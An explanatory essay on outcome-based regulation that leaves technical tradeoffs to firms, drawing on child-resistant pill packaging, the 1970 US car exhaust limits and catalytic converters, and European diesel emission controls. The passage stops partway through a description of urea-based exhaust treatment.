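# When Regulators Leave Technical Tradeoffs to the Firms They Regulate

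## Outcome standards and the choices they leave open

A regulator that wants firms to behave differently can tell them what to install, or can state the result it wants and let each firm decide how to achieve it. Lawyers and economists usually call the second kind of rule a performance standard, though outcome standard is a plainer name. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make a house's walls solid and left the method to him. In the United States, performance standards have been official policy since 1993, when President Clinton ordered federal agencies to set performance objectives wherever feasible. Later administrations kept the principle, according to *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019).

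Such a rule leaves many choices to the firm. Many are trivial, such as which supplier or plastic to use. But some are delegated tradeoffs, where two things people want are in conflict and the firm has to decide how much of each they should get because the rule doesn't.

### Three rules for one pill bottle

In the United States, a bottle of aspirin has to keep small children out and let adults in. Congress required this in the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, enforces it. The current rule, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), sets numerical targets. Testers give closed packages to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months and ask them to open them. At least 85 percent of the children must fail in the first five minutes. A tester then shows them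 how, and at least 80 percent must still have failed after another five minutes. In a separate test, at least 90 percent of older adults must manage the package. The rule is an outcome standard, so it requires no particular cap, and the Commission has no power to prescribe one. A company may use a push-and-turn cap, a blister pack or a new design.

A design standard for the same bottle would specify a push-and-turn cap of a certain diameter that opens at a certain force. An inspector could check the cap with a ruler and a spring gauge, without testing it on children.

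A management-based rule would require each drug company to study how children get at its products, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan, but would not specify caps or test scores. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government under such rules as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, they conclude that such rules can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to provide most environmental protection.

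Real rules mix these types, and the boundaries between them are unclear. The 2019 paper reports that a co-author often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." At the other end, a US court remarked in 1988 that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. A delegated tradeoff depends on how much choice the firm has left, and a tightly written outcome standard can leave less choice than a vague design standard.

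### Why regulators hand the choice over

The usual argument for outcome standards is that firms know their products and costs better than the regulator does. A drug company knows what its tablets do to plastic, what its filling line can handle and what a new cap would cost, while the Commission learns these things late and often from the company. If each firm picks its own cheapest way of reaching the result, the total cost falls.

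Technology also changes faster than rules do. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, complained that American environmental law was full of phrases like "best available technology". They wrote that legislating as if one technology were the best almost guarantees that nobody will look for a better one.

Officials can avoid blame by leaving tradeoffs to firms, though they seldom give this as a reason. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that members of Congress hand lawmaking to agencies so they can take credit for the goal and escape blame for the costs. The same reasoning applies to leaving choices to firms. The 1970 act requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". Both requirements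 are popular, but the act has no rule for trading one against the other. It is hard to establish whether Congress was avoiding that choice or trusted engineers to make it, since either motive would have produced the same wording.

There are also arguments against outcome standards. Some firms, especially small ones, would rather follow an instruction than pay to work out their own answer. The regulator also has to be able to measure the result. This is easy for emissions from a chimney with a continuous monitor, but for a nuclear meltdown regulators have to rely on simulations. At the 2002 workshop that Coglianese and Nash wrote up, one participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that model their own safety.

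The evidence that outcome standards work better than design standards is also weaker than their popularity suggests. The organisers of that workshop found no systematic study comparing outcome standards with other kinds of rule, despite asking the officials and scholars present, searching the literature and posting the question to an international mailing list. Fourteen years later, Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) still called the superiority of outcome standards largely theoretical.

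### The tradeoff curve

A tradeoff curve is the set of best combinations of two goals that present technology allows. Moving along it means getting more of one goal and less of the other. The figures for the pill bottle example are invented, and each row is a cap of a different stiffness.

| Cap | Children it keeps out | Older adults who can open it, present mechanism | Older adults who can open it, new mechanism |
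|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 92% | 96% |
| Medium | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Stiff | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Very stiff | 95% | 60% | 75% |

With the present mechanism, going from the loose cap to the medium one keeps out five more children in every hundred and locks out seven more adults. Keeping out the next five children locks out ten more adults, and keeping out five more after that locks out another fifteen. Most tradeoff curves get steeper like this toward the ends.

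A firm can make three changes on this table that look alike from outside. A firm selling a badly made cap that keeps out 80 percent of children and admits 75 percent of adults can improve on both counts by copying a competitor. A firm already selling one of the caps in the third column can move up or down that column, doing better on one goal and worse on the other. Or a firm can invent the new mechanism and move to the fourth column. Only the invention moves the curve, and innovation here means only a technical advance that lets firms meet both goals better than was possible before.

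The wording of the rule determines which of these a firm must do. Suppose the rule requires that 85 percent of children fail to open the cap and sets no requirement for adults. Three of the four current caps pass, and the firm can choose whether 85 percent of adults or only 60 percent can open their own medicine. If the rule also requires that 90 percent of adults succeed, no cap with the current mechanism passes. A rule that existing technology cannot meet is called a technology-forcing rule.

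Until the 1990s, the adult half of the American test for child-resistant packaging used people aged 18 to 45 and allowed them five minutes. Many caps that passed were very hard to use. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) reported that between 22 and 64 percent of 800 people in that age range, depending on the type of package, found typical passing packages difficult. People responded by leaving the caps off. In a study of about 2,000 cases in which children had swallowed medicine, 18 percent of the reclosable containers had a loose or missing cap beforehand. In a statement that CPSC (1995) published, Ann Brown, who chaired the agency, gave this as the reason for changing the test. The new panel consisted of 100 adults aged 50 to 70, who had to open the package within five minutes and then open and properly reclose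 it within one minute.

Coglianese uses the episode as an example of tunnel vision, in which a regulator focuses on one goal while firms sacrifice another. This is slightly unfair, because the old rule did include an adult test. But the test was too easy to catch the problem, so firms were in effect choosing how hard a cap might be for a 65-year-old to open. The Commission removed much of that choice in 1995.

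### Problems that research can solve, and problems it cannot

The kind of conflict a rule leaves to firms matters a great deal. Some conflicts are engineering problems. When the Commission proposed its new test, a commenter told it that nobody could make a single-dose pack that both resisted children and suited older people. In the Commission's tests, about 94 percent of older adults succeeded with a child-resistant blister pack already in commercial use, which had a notch inside and an instruction to cut it open with scissors. Porter and van der Linde report that scientists at the electronics firm Raytheon at first thought it impossible to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals. They then adopted a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to run and raised average product quality. The best-known example is the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust.

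Other conflicts are mathematical. Suppose a cap opens for anyone who can apply a certain force, and some 70-year-olds have a weaker grip than some four-year-olds. Then no choice of force admits every adult and stops every child. Better springs cannot fix this, because the two groups overlap in strength. The scissors avoid the conflict only because strength no longer determines who can open the package. A mathematical conflict therefore holds only as long as its assumptions do, and it is permanent when those assumptions are part of what people are asking for. Algorithms that score people face a permanent conflict of this kind. A theorem shows that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold together if the groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs and the predictions are imperfect. More research cannot remove this conflict, so a firm has to choose which definitions to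 satisfy.

Other choices are between values. If the best cap engineers can design still locks out five in a hundred arthritic patients, no experiment can determine how many patients it is acceptable to lock out to prevent one child from being poisoned. Congress partly left this choice to customers. A manufacturer may sell one size of a nonprescription product in an ordinary package if the label says it is for households without young children, and a pharmacist may use an easy-to-open bottle if the buyer or the doctor asks. Congress was deciding who should bear a risk, and a firm makes the same kind of decision when it chooses how stiff to make a cap, even if its engineers call the choice technical.

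Only an engineering problem leaves room for innovation in the sense used here. Real cases often combine engineering problems with value choices. An invention can make a value choice less painful by improving the available tradeoffs, but somebody still has to choose among them.

### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

When a regulator leaves a tradeoff to firms, they may innovate. To show that they did, an investigator needs figures for both goals, before and after the rule, taken from ordinary use. The investigator also needs some reason to credit the rule, such as slower progress at comparable firms it did not cover. Patent counts are evidence of effort and little else. If there are figures only for the regulated goal, a large gain may have come from sacrificing the other goal rather than from innovation.

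Box-ticking means meeting a documented or tested requirement without improving real performance. It shows up as a gap between the firm's test results or files and a measure the firm does not control. Gaming is similar, but the firm deliberately improves the measured figure without improving what the figure is meant to measure. The old pill bottle caps worked less well at home than their laboratory scores implied, but they are not a clear case of box-ticking, because the Commission also found that the 1970 act had significantly reduced childhood poisonings.

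In a race to the bottom, firms move to the cheaper side of a tradeoff because their rivals do or are expected to. An industry-wide decline in the neglected goal is necessary evidence of a race but not proof, because firms that each cut costs for their own reasons would produce the same decline. Stronger evidence is that one firm's move follows another's. For example, a company may hold out until a competitor cheapens its product, or name the competitor as its reason in internal papers.

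### Why a firm might invent, file papers or shift its effort

The optimistic prediction comes from Porter and van der Linde, who argued that firms miss profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and poor information. Economists tend to assume instead that firms already do whatever is profitable, so any new rule must add cost. In a voluntary lighting programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, nearly 80 percent of the projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before joining. Porter and van der Linde argued that a strict rule draws managers' attention to waste they had overlooked. They also thought strict rules work better than mild ones, because firms can meet a mild rule by adding treatment equipment at the end of the pipe, while a strict rule forces them to redesign the product or process.

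They added that the rule should leave the method to industry and be predictable for years at a time. They preferred pollution taxes and tradable permits to fixed limits because they thought a fixed limit gives a firm no reason to go beyond it and tends to stall improvement until the next limit arrives.

Their evidence was mostly case studies, which they admitted could not prove the general claim, and critics disputed the totals. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises the reply by Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney: American spending on pollution control came to $102 billion in 1992, against estimated savings of under $2 billion. These figures undermine the idea that regulation generally pays for itself, but do much less damage to the narrower idea that it prompts invention. *Revisiting the Porter Hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers, found that environmental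 regulation did on the whole increase green innovation and that flexible rules could foster it. However, a green invention may not have improved the other goal in the tradeoff, so this support is weaker than it first appears.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how box-ticking arises in her work on American employers and civil rights law, beginning with an article in 1992. The law banned discrimination but did not define compliance in detail. Employers responded with visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which she called symbolic structures. Only some of these changed how managers hired and promoted, but all of them signalled compliance, and over time judges came to treat their presence as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. In her account, this can happen without anyone being cynical. Employers with a vague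 duty need to show that they are making an effort, personnel officers and lawyers supply the proof, and people gradually come to treat that proof as fulfilling the duty. Her cases concern civil rights at work, so applying her argument to vehicle emissions or software extends it, but vague rules and audiences that look at documents are common in other fields too.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal who pays an agent, and an agent who divides effort among several tasks. Suppose the agent puts effort *t₁* into a task the principal can measure and *t₂* into one it cannot, and the agent's cost depends only on the total, *t₁ + t₂*. The principal pays *α* for each unit of measured effort and nothing for unmeasured effort. Shifting one unit of effort from the second task to the first then raises the agent's pay by *α* without changing the agent's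 cost. The agent therefore shifts all effort to the measured task for any positive *α*, however small.

Their example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would crowd out curiosity and writing. The model supports that concern. If an important task is hard to measure, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus, assuming people will do some work willingly. More generally, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it.

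The model can be applied to regulation by treating the firm as the agent and the threat of a fine as the pay. The fit is loose, since firms also answer to customers and courts, who may care about the unmeasured goal. Still, the model predicts, as Porter and van der Linde's account does not, that a stricter limit on the measured goal can make the unmeasured one worse. It also suggests design standards as a remedy, since these are constraints, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that principals fall back on constraints where they cannot assess performance.

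### Two firms and a fine

The discussion so far has left out competition between firms. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each can either work carefully toward a goal the regulator does not measure or neglect it to save money. The figures are yearly profits in arbitrary units, with firm A's first.

| | B careful | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A cuts** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

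If B is careful, A earns 10 by being careful and 13 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by cutting. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A may cut to take advantage of a careful rival, which gains it 3, or to protect itself against one that has already cut, which gains it 2.

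Suppose a firm that cuts expects to pay a fine of *F* on average. Against a careful rival, cutting brings 13 − *F*, which is less than the 10 from staying careful if *F* is above 3. Against a rival that cuts, it brings 8 − *F*, which is less than the 6 from staying careful if *F* is above 2. An expected fine above 3 therefore makes staying careful the better choice in both situations. If the expected fine is between 2 and 3, a firm does better to cut when its rival is careful and to stay careful when its rival cuts, so the industry settles with one of each.

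The expected fine is the size of the fine times the chance of paying it. If the regulator catches one case in ten, the fine has to exceed 30, three times a careful firm's yearly profit. Montgomery and colleagues advise regulators to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. Porter and van der Linde wrote that one use of regulation is to stop a company from gaining ground by avoiding investments its rivals have made.

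The two firms can also stay at 10 without fines if they face each other every year and each will cut for good once the other has. Cutting then gains a firm 3 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year, so care is worthwhile as long as the firm values next year's profit at 60 percent or more of this year's. But this works only if each firm notices when the other cuts, just as a fine works only if the regulator notices. When a goal is unmeasured, often neither can. The problem is worse where the firm also does the measuring, as when banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

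## Car exhaust limits in the United States and the catalytic converter

Regulators can check car exhaust more easily than most things a firm might neglect, because a laboratory can run a car on rollers through a fixed driving cycle and measure its emissions. The three pollutants that matter here are hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned petrol; carbon monoxide, which comes from partly burned petrol; and nitrogen oxides, which form when the engine's heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. In 1951 A. J. Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology showed that vehicles were a key source of southern California's smog, and by 1970 Congress had lost patience with carmakers' progress in reducing emissions.

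In the Clean Air Act Amendments of December 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90 percent in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion in their 1976 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted these percentages into grams-per-mile limits that a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

| Grams per mile | Car with no controls | 1974 limit | Limit under the 1970 amendments | Model year due | Model year it took effect |
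|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 28 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.40 | 1976 | 1994 |

The figures for uncontrolled cars come from a ruling by William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The dates the limits took effect come from Lee, Veloso and Hounshell's *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007).

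No production car could meet these limits in 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief sponsor, said that Congress would be asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The limits were therefore technology-forcing, a term that the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses only where the technology has already worked in an experiment or a pilot.

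Congress set a limit for each pollutant but did not require a particular device. Carmakers could not reduce one pollutant by letting another exceed its limit. Congress left them to decide how to balance clean exhaust against fuel economy, price and smooth running, and it set no fuel economy standard until 1975.

### Three pollutants and one supply of oxygen

A petrol engine needs about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel, by weight, to burn the fuel completely. With less air the mixture is "rich", and some of the petrol leaves the engine as carbon monoxide or hydrocarbons. With more air it is "lean", and more of the petrol burns. Nitrogen oxides form above about 1,600°C, which an engine tends to reach when it is burning its fuel well. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), by the historian Ann Johnson for Equitable Growth, describes how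 engineers in the 1960s had often raised combustion temperatures to burn off hydrocarbons, and how lowering them again to limit nitrogen oxides threatened to bring the hydrocarbons back.

Treating the gases after they leave the engine runs into the same difficulty. Carbon monoxide becomes harmless by gaining oxygen:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

Hydrocarbons also need oxygen, and turn into carbon dioxide and water. Nitrogen oxides become harmless by losing oxygen, for instance to carbon monoxide:

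2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

If the exhaust contains plenty of spare oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with that oxygen instead of the nitrogen oxides, so the nitrogen oxides remain. If it contains very little, the nitrogen oxides break down, but some carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons have nothing left to react with.

Carmakers first responded by adjusting the engine. They fired the spark later, ran leaner mixtures and pumped extra air into the exhaust to burn off leftover fuel. They reduced nitrogen oxides with exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back into the cylinders to dilute the mixture and cool the flame. These measures lowered emissions somewhat, but they reduced power and used more fuel. The National Academy of Sciences, which advised the EPA, estimated that the systems planned for 1975 could use up to 12 percent more fuel than 1973 prototypes. Cars stalled and hesitated,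 and some owners tampered with the controls, much as people had left the caps off their pill bottles. Carmakers were moving along the kind of tradeoff curve described earlier, accepting worse performance and fuel economy in exchange for lower emissions.

### Two converters

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe where gases pass over a surface coated with small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which speed up reactions without being used up. Carmakers fitted the first version, the two-way or oxidation converter, to most 1975 models. It reduced only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The engine ran lean, or a pump added air, so that the exhaust held spare oxygen, which the converter used to finish burning the fuel. Nitrogen oxides passed through the converter, and engineers still controlled them by recirculating exhaust.

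The two-way converter still eased the conflict, because engineers no longer had to clean up the fuel inside the cylinder and could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors told Congress that the fuel saved would repay the device's $150 price. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reproduces EPA estimates that the average General Motors car went from 12.0 miles per gallon in 1974 to 15.4 in 1975. The converter cannot account for all of that gain, since Ford fitted converters to 70 percent of its cars that year and its average fell from 14.8 to 13.6. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides had also stayed at 3.1 grams, so carmakers did not yet have to solve the harder half of the problem.

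The three-way converter treats all three pollutants. Its surface also contains rhodium, which speeds up the reaction that removes oxygen from nitrogen oxides. All three reactions run well together only when the engine's mixture is very close to the ideal ratio of air to fuel. A slightly lean mixture sharply reduces the removal of nitrogen oxides, and a slightly rich one sharply reduces the removal of the other two pollutants. An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture steady enough.

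Engineers solved this with feedback. A sensor in the exhaust pipe measures how much oxygen remains after combustion and sends a reading to a computer, which adds fuel when there is too much oxygen and reduces it when there is too little. The computer makes these adjustments continuously while the car is moving, so the mixture stays within the narrow range where the converter works.

In June 1976 the California Air Resources Board, the state's clean-air regulator, published tests of four Volvos with this system. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, they emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, all within the limits Congress had set in 1970. The cars averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, more than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states, because Volvo had been able to remove the recirculation and the delayed spark. However, the fuel injection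 that the system relied on cost about $150 more than a carburettor.

When General Motors replaced the two-way catalytic converter in its California Pontiac Sunbird with a three-way system for 1978, city fuel economy rose from 20 to 23 miles per gallon. Nitrogen oxides fell only from 1.3 to 1.2 grams per mile, and carbon monoxide rose from 2.5 to 5.7, still well within California's limit of 9. The new system eased the tradeoff between emissions and fuel economy, and General Motors used the improvement mainly to save fuel. These are all laboratory figures, which can differ greatly from a car's performance on the road, as diesel cars later showed.

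### Bargaining over the deadline

Regulators had reason to doubt what carmakers told them about feasibility. In March 1964 the companies told California they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the companies found that they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. Five years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. They settled, and according to a history from MIT OpenCourseWare, the judgment barred them from exchanging unpublished policies on pollution devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set the limits. That same year Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper to engineers called "We've done the job—What's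 Next?" He put the cost of developing further controls at $10 billion and warned that the controls would probably increase fuel use.

The 1970 amendments included what one senator called an "escape hatch", which let the EPA postpone the limits for one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed. The EPA collected results from 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the 1975 limits and none had run 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus refused the postponement anyway. His staff had taken each car's emissions at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by a factor for wear, adjusted for fuel and other variables, and predicted that the manufacturers could comply.

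The suppliers took his side. Engelhard, a precious metals company that was developing a converter with Ford, announced in 1972 that one had lasted the full 50,000 miles. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking up, which Chrysler denied.

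In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the EPA's refusal to postpone the limits back to the agency. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) compared the two possible mistakes. Postponing the limits unnecessarily would do little environmental harm, since 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing to postpone them could put a great many people out of work, and the EPA had not shown that its predictions were reliable enough to justify that risk.

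He also explained why a very strict deadline can be weak. The EPA could in theory stop the sale of any car that failed, but about one American job in seven depended on the car industry, and everyone knew the agency would never shut it down. If one big company missed the limit, the government would probably relax it for all. That would hurt whichever company had prepared best, because the cleaner cars of the day drove worse and would have to compete with a laggard's livelier models. A company that expects a late reprieve therefore has a reason not to get ahead.

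Leventhal took Ford to be the leader. Two months later, after new hearings, the EPA estimated that General Motors could certify 93 percent of its sales under the 1975 limits, Ford 55 percent and Chrysler none. Outsiders plainly found it hard to tell which company was ahead. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies these proceedings as an example of regulators having to produce technical knowledge for themselves. Suppliers helped a great deal, sometimes by urging caution. Walker Manufacturing, which made converter housings, warned that a nationwide launch might go wrong, and Ruckelshaus gave the warning weight because Walker stood to lose money from a delay.

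In April 1973 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, postponed the 1975 limits by a year and set interim ones. In most of the country cars could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide per mile, about half the 1974 figures, and he expected most models to manage this without converters. In California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold, the limits were 0.9 and 9, which he thought would require a converter on every conventional car. California already had its own standards and inspectors. Makers would learn to mass-produce converters there, and if the first batch failed, the damage would be limited.

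Most makers went further than regulators had required. According to the National Research Council, 81 percent of new cars in the 1975 model year had two-way converters. General Motors fitted them to all its cars, including small ones that could have met the limits without them. The company wanted the fuel savings because it had the worst mileage of any American maker in 1974. It also needed to recover its spending on converters, which one observer estimated at about $215 million. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, General Motors testified that converters were ready.

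The government let carmakers choose their equipment, but catalytic converters were a workable choice only because it also regulated the fuel that oil companies sold. Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and lead ruins the catalyst. The carmakers' researchers had noted this in 1957, but thought it more practical to invent a lead-resistant catalyst than to take lead out of the fuel. Nobody managed to invent one. In December 1972 the EPA ordered that suitable unleaded petrol be generally available by July 1974. Schmalensee and Stavins (2019), in *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, date the phasing down of lead from the rules that required unleaded petrol in cars with converters.

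The nitrogen oxide limit was the most contentious. Chrysler had developed a "lean-burn" engine that ran at about 18 parts of air to one of fuel and needed no converter, but it could not meet a tight limit on nitrogen oxides. In early 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, postponed the stricter limits again, this time because of fears, which never came true, that converters would emit harmful sulphates. In June President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, and the White House gave the suspected health risk and better fuel economy as reasons (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). According to the Congressional Record, carmakers warned that the limits due in 1977 and 1978 would force them to stop making some models and would add to unemployment.

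The Volvo results came out in the middle of this argument. Until then, Congress had been considering dropping the nitrogen oxide requirement, and early in 1975 a General Motors vice president had called the three-way converter merely "a theoretical possibility". Ford's chief of car engineering dismissed the state's announcement as "half a press release". In August 1977 Congress reached a compromise. The original hydrocarbon limit would apply from 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, but the nitrogen oxide limit would fall to 1.0 gram in 1981 instead of 0.40.

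Carmakers installed three-way converters and fuel injection almost exactly when they had to. The two technologies, which the National Research Council counts together, were on 4.6 percent of new cars in 1980 and 69 percent in 1981.

### Patents and suppliers

Lee and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence that the limits prompted invention. They searched American patent records by keyword and technical class and found 2,098 successful applications that firms filed for emission control technology between 1970 and 1998. Filings rose steeply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade, stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, and climbed again after Congress tightened the limits in 1990.

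To test the link, they measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the emission equipment on each car. They then estimated how patenting varied with the previous year's cost in each of seven periods, controlling for the general level of car patents. The coefficient was positive and statistically significant for 1970–73 (0.061, standard error 0.014) and 1990–93 (0.003, standard error 0.001), so costlier requirements went with more patents in those periods. It was mostly indistinguishable from zero in the quieter periods, and slightly negative for 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the deadlines. The results for 1970–73 and 1990–93 held for carmakers and suppliers separately, and in a narrower analysis of the fifteen firms with the most patents.

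The strongest of these estimates has two problems. The researchers assumed that equipment costs did not change from 1970 to 1972, so with a one-year lag, three of the four years in the 1970–73 period have the same cost figure, which leaves very little variation to estimate from. The regressions also include no years before 1970, so they cannot show how much the law increased patenting beyond what was already under way. The pattern over three decades, in which filings rise with each strict law and fall in between, is more persuasive than any one coefficient.

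Lee and colleagues present their results as support for the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed regulation spurs innovation, but the support is partial. They also asked whether American firms had become more inventive than foreign ones, as Porter and van der Linde would predict. Once they accounted for foreign patents, the effect on American firms in the early 1970s shrank and was only weakly significant, and the effect in the early 1990s disappeared. They could not say whether the work on exhaust had displaced other research.

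Patents do not show who made the important inventions. Dexter concluded that firms outside the car industry had developed the core of the three-way system, although General Motors and Ford had spent heavily. Engelhard made the catalyst for the Volvo, and the German parts maker Bosch supplied the fuel injection, electronic controls and oxygen sensor. Volvo and Saab, which adopted the system first, apparently contributed little to the engineering. They took the commercial risk because rising Swedish wages and a strong krona were making their cars expensive, and they wanted a technical advantage in the American market.

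The limits applied to carmakers, but much of the invention came from suppliers that the law did not regulate, largely because the two had different incentives. A carmaker that admitted converters were feasible would have to pay for them. Engelhard and its competitor Universal Oil Products had no other car-parts business to put at risk and stood to gain a vast new market.

### How much the law caused

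The oxidation, or two-way, converter existed before 1970. Manufacturers sold catalysts for mining machinery in the 1950s, and in 1957 a research group from the car companies named oxidation catalysts as the most promising way to deal with hydrocarbons. California certified three of them in 1964, but carmakers chose to adjust their engines instead, although only Chrysler's adjustments were cheaper than the suppliers' devices. For the two-way converter, then, the law mainly led companies to make a known device that could last 50,000 miles and be produced by the million, which took substantial technical work. By the EPA's second hearings in 1973, six General Motors cars had completed the full distance and three of them met the limits at the end, compared with none a year earlier.

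More of the three-way converter's development came after 1970, but the law was not the only cause. Chemists had known for some years that adding rhodium would remove nitrogen oxides, and Universal Oil Products was proposing a three-way device by 1973. The device still needed a way to control the mixture of air and fuel. Dexter dates serious work on the system to the early 1970s, when the strict limits became law and the necessary electronics became cheap and widely available. Electronic fuel injection had reached the market in the late 1960s. Electronics would have improved without the Clean Air Act, and some of the gains in fuel economy might have followed.

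Carmakers seem unlikely to have fitted the converters without a law, because few drivers would pay extra for cleaner air that everybody else would breathe too. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970–71, made this argument at the time. Adoption also jumped from 4.6 to 69 percent in a single model year, which coincided with a legal deadline and came long after the technology went on sale in California.

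The postponements make it harder to say what made carmakers develop cleaner technology. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, use the 1970 amendments to study how such rules work in practice. The central puzzle is that carmakers kept introducing new technology even though the deadlines were repeatedly postponed. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, written soon after the events, lists unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement hampered by court disputes. Carmakers would have had little reason to invest if they had believed the limits would be dropped.

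The threat remained credible for several reasons. Each postponement came with an interim limit, and the one for 1975 required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions 83 percent below those of an uncontrolled car. California was a large market where regulators could block the sale of dirty cars without shutting down the industry. The carmakers also could not maintain a united position. The antitrust judgment barred joint statements, General Motors had invested in converters, and Volvo and Honda had shown that clean cars were possible. Honda's low-emission engine had met the original 1975 limits in EPA tests in December 1972 without a converter.

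Progress slowed on nitrogen oxides, where Congress relaxed the limit. Volvo's test cars emitted 0.17 grams per mile in 1976, but Congress set the 1981 limit at 1.0 gram. American carmakers did not have to meet the original limit of 0.40 grams until the 1994 model year, eighteen years after it was first due.

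## Diesel cars in Europe: clean exhaust against cost and fuel use

Three-way converters controlled nitrogen oxides in petrol cars, but they do not work on diesels. They need exhaust with almost no spare oxygen, and a diesel engine normally runs on far more air than its fuel can use. Diesels were nevertheless big business in Europe. BMW, Daimler (the maker of Mercedes) and Volkswagen together earned €81 billion from diesel vehicles in 2017, against €55 billion from petrol ones, according to *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Road transport produced about 40 percent of the EU's nitrogen oxides, and diesels accounted for 80 percent of that. These gases help form fine particles and ozone in the air, both of which shorten lives.

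### Heat, soot and urea

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel without a spark. Hotter combustion with more oxygen burns the fuel more completely, which reduces fuel use, soot and carbon monoxide. As in a petrol engine, these conditions also produce more nitrogen oxides, so a diesel tuned to save fuel tends to make more of them.

Engineers can cool the flame by recirculating exhaust, as American carmakers did in the 1970s. The English judge Sara Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, described the drawbacks of this in a diesel. The engine burns more fuel and makes more soot. The soot collects in a filter, which the engine has to clean from time to time by burning still more fuel. Soot and sticky residues can also jam the recirculation valve, and the car may then jerk or stall.

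Some makers added a lean NOx trap, a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides for 30 seconds to a few minutes. The engine then purges the trap by briefly burning a richer fuel mixture, and the extra fuel converts the stored gas into harmless nitrogen. Traps were fairly cheap, at about €437 a car by Alé-Chilet and colleagues' estimate, but they use fuel, and an interrupted purge can release more nitrogen oxides than a car with no trap would emit.

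Selective catalytic reduction, which truck makers already used, cleans the exhaust and leaves the engine free to run hot. An injector sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust pipe, where it breaks down into ammonia. On the surface of a catalyst, the ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides:

4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

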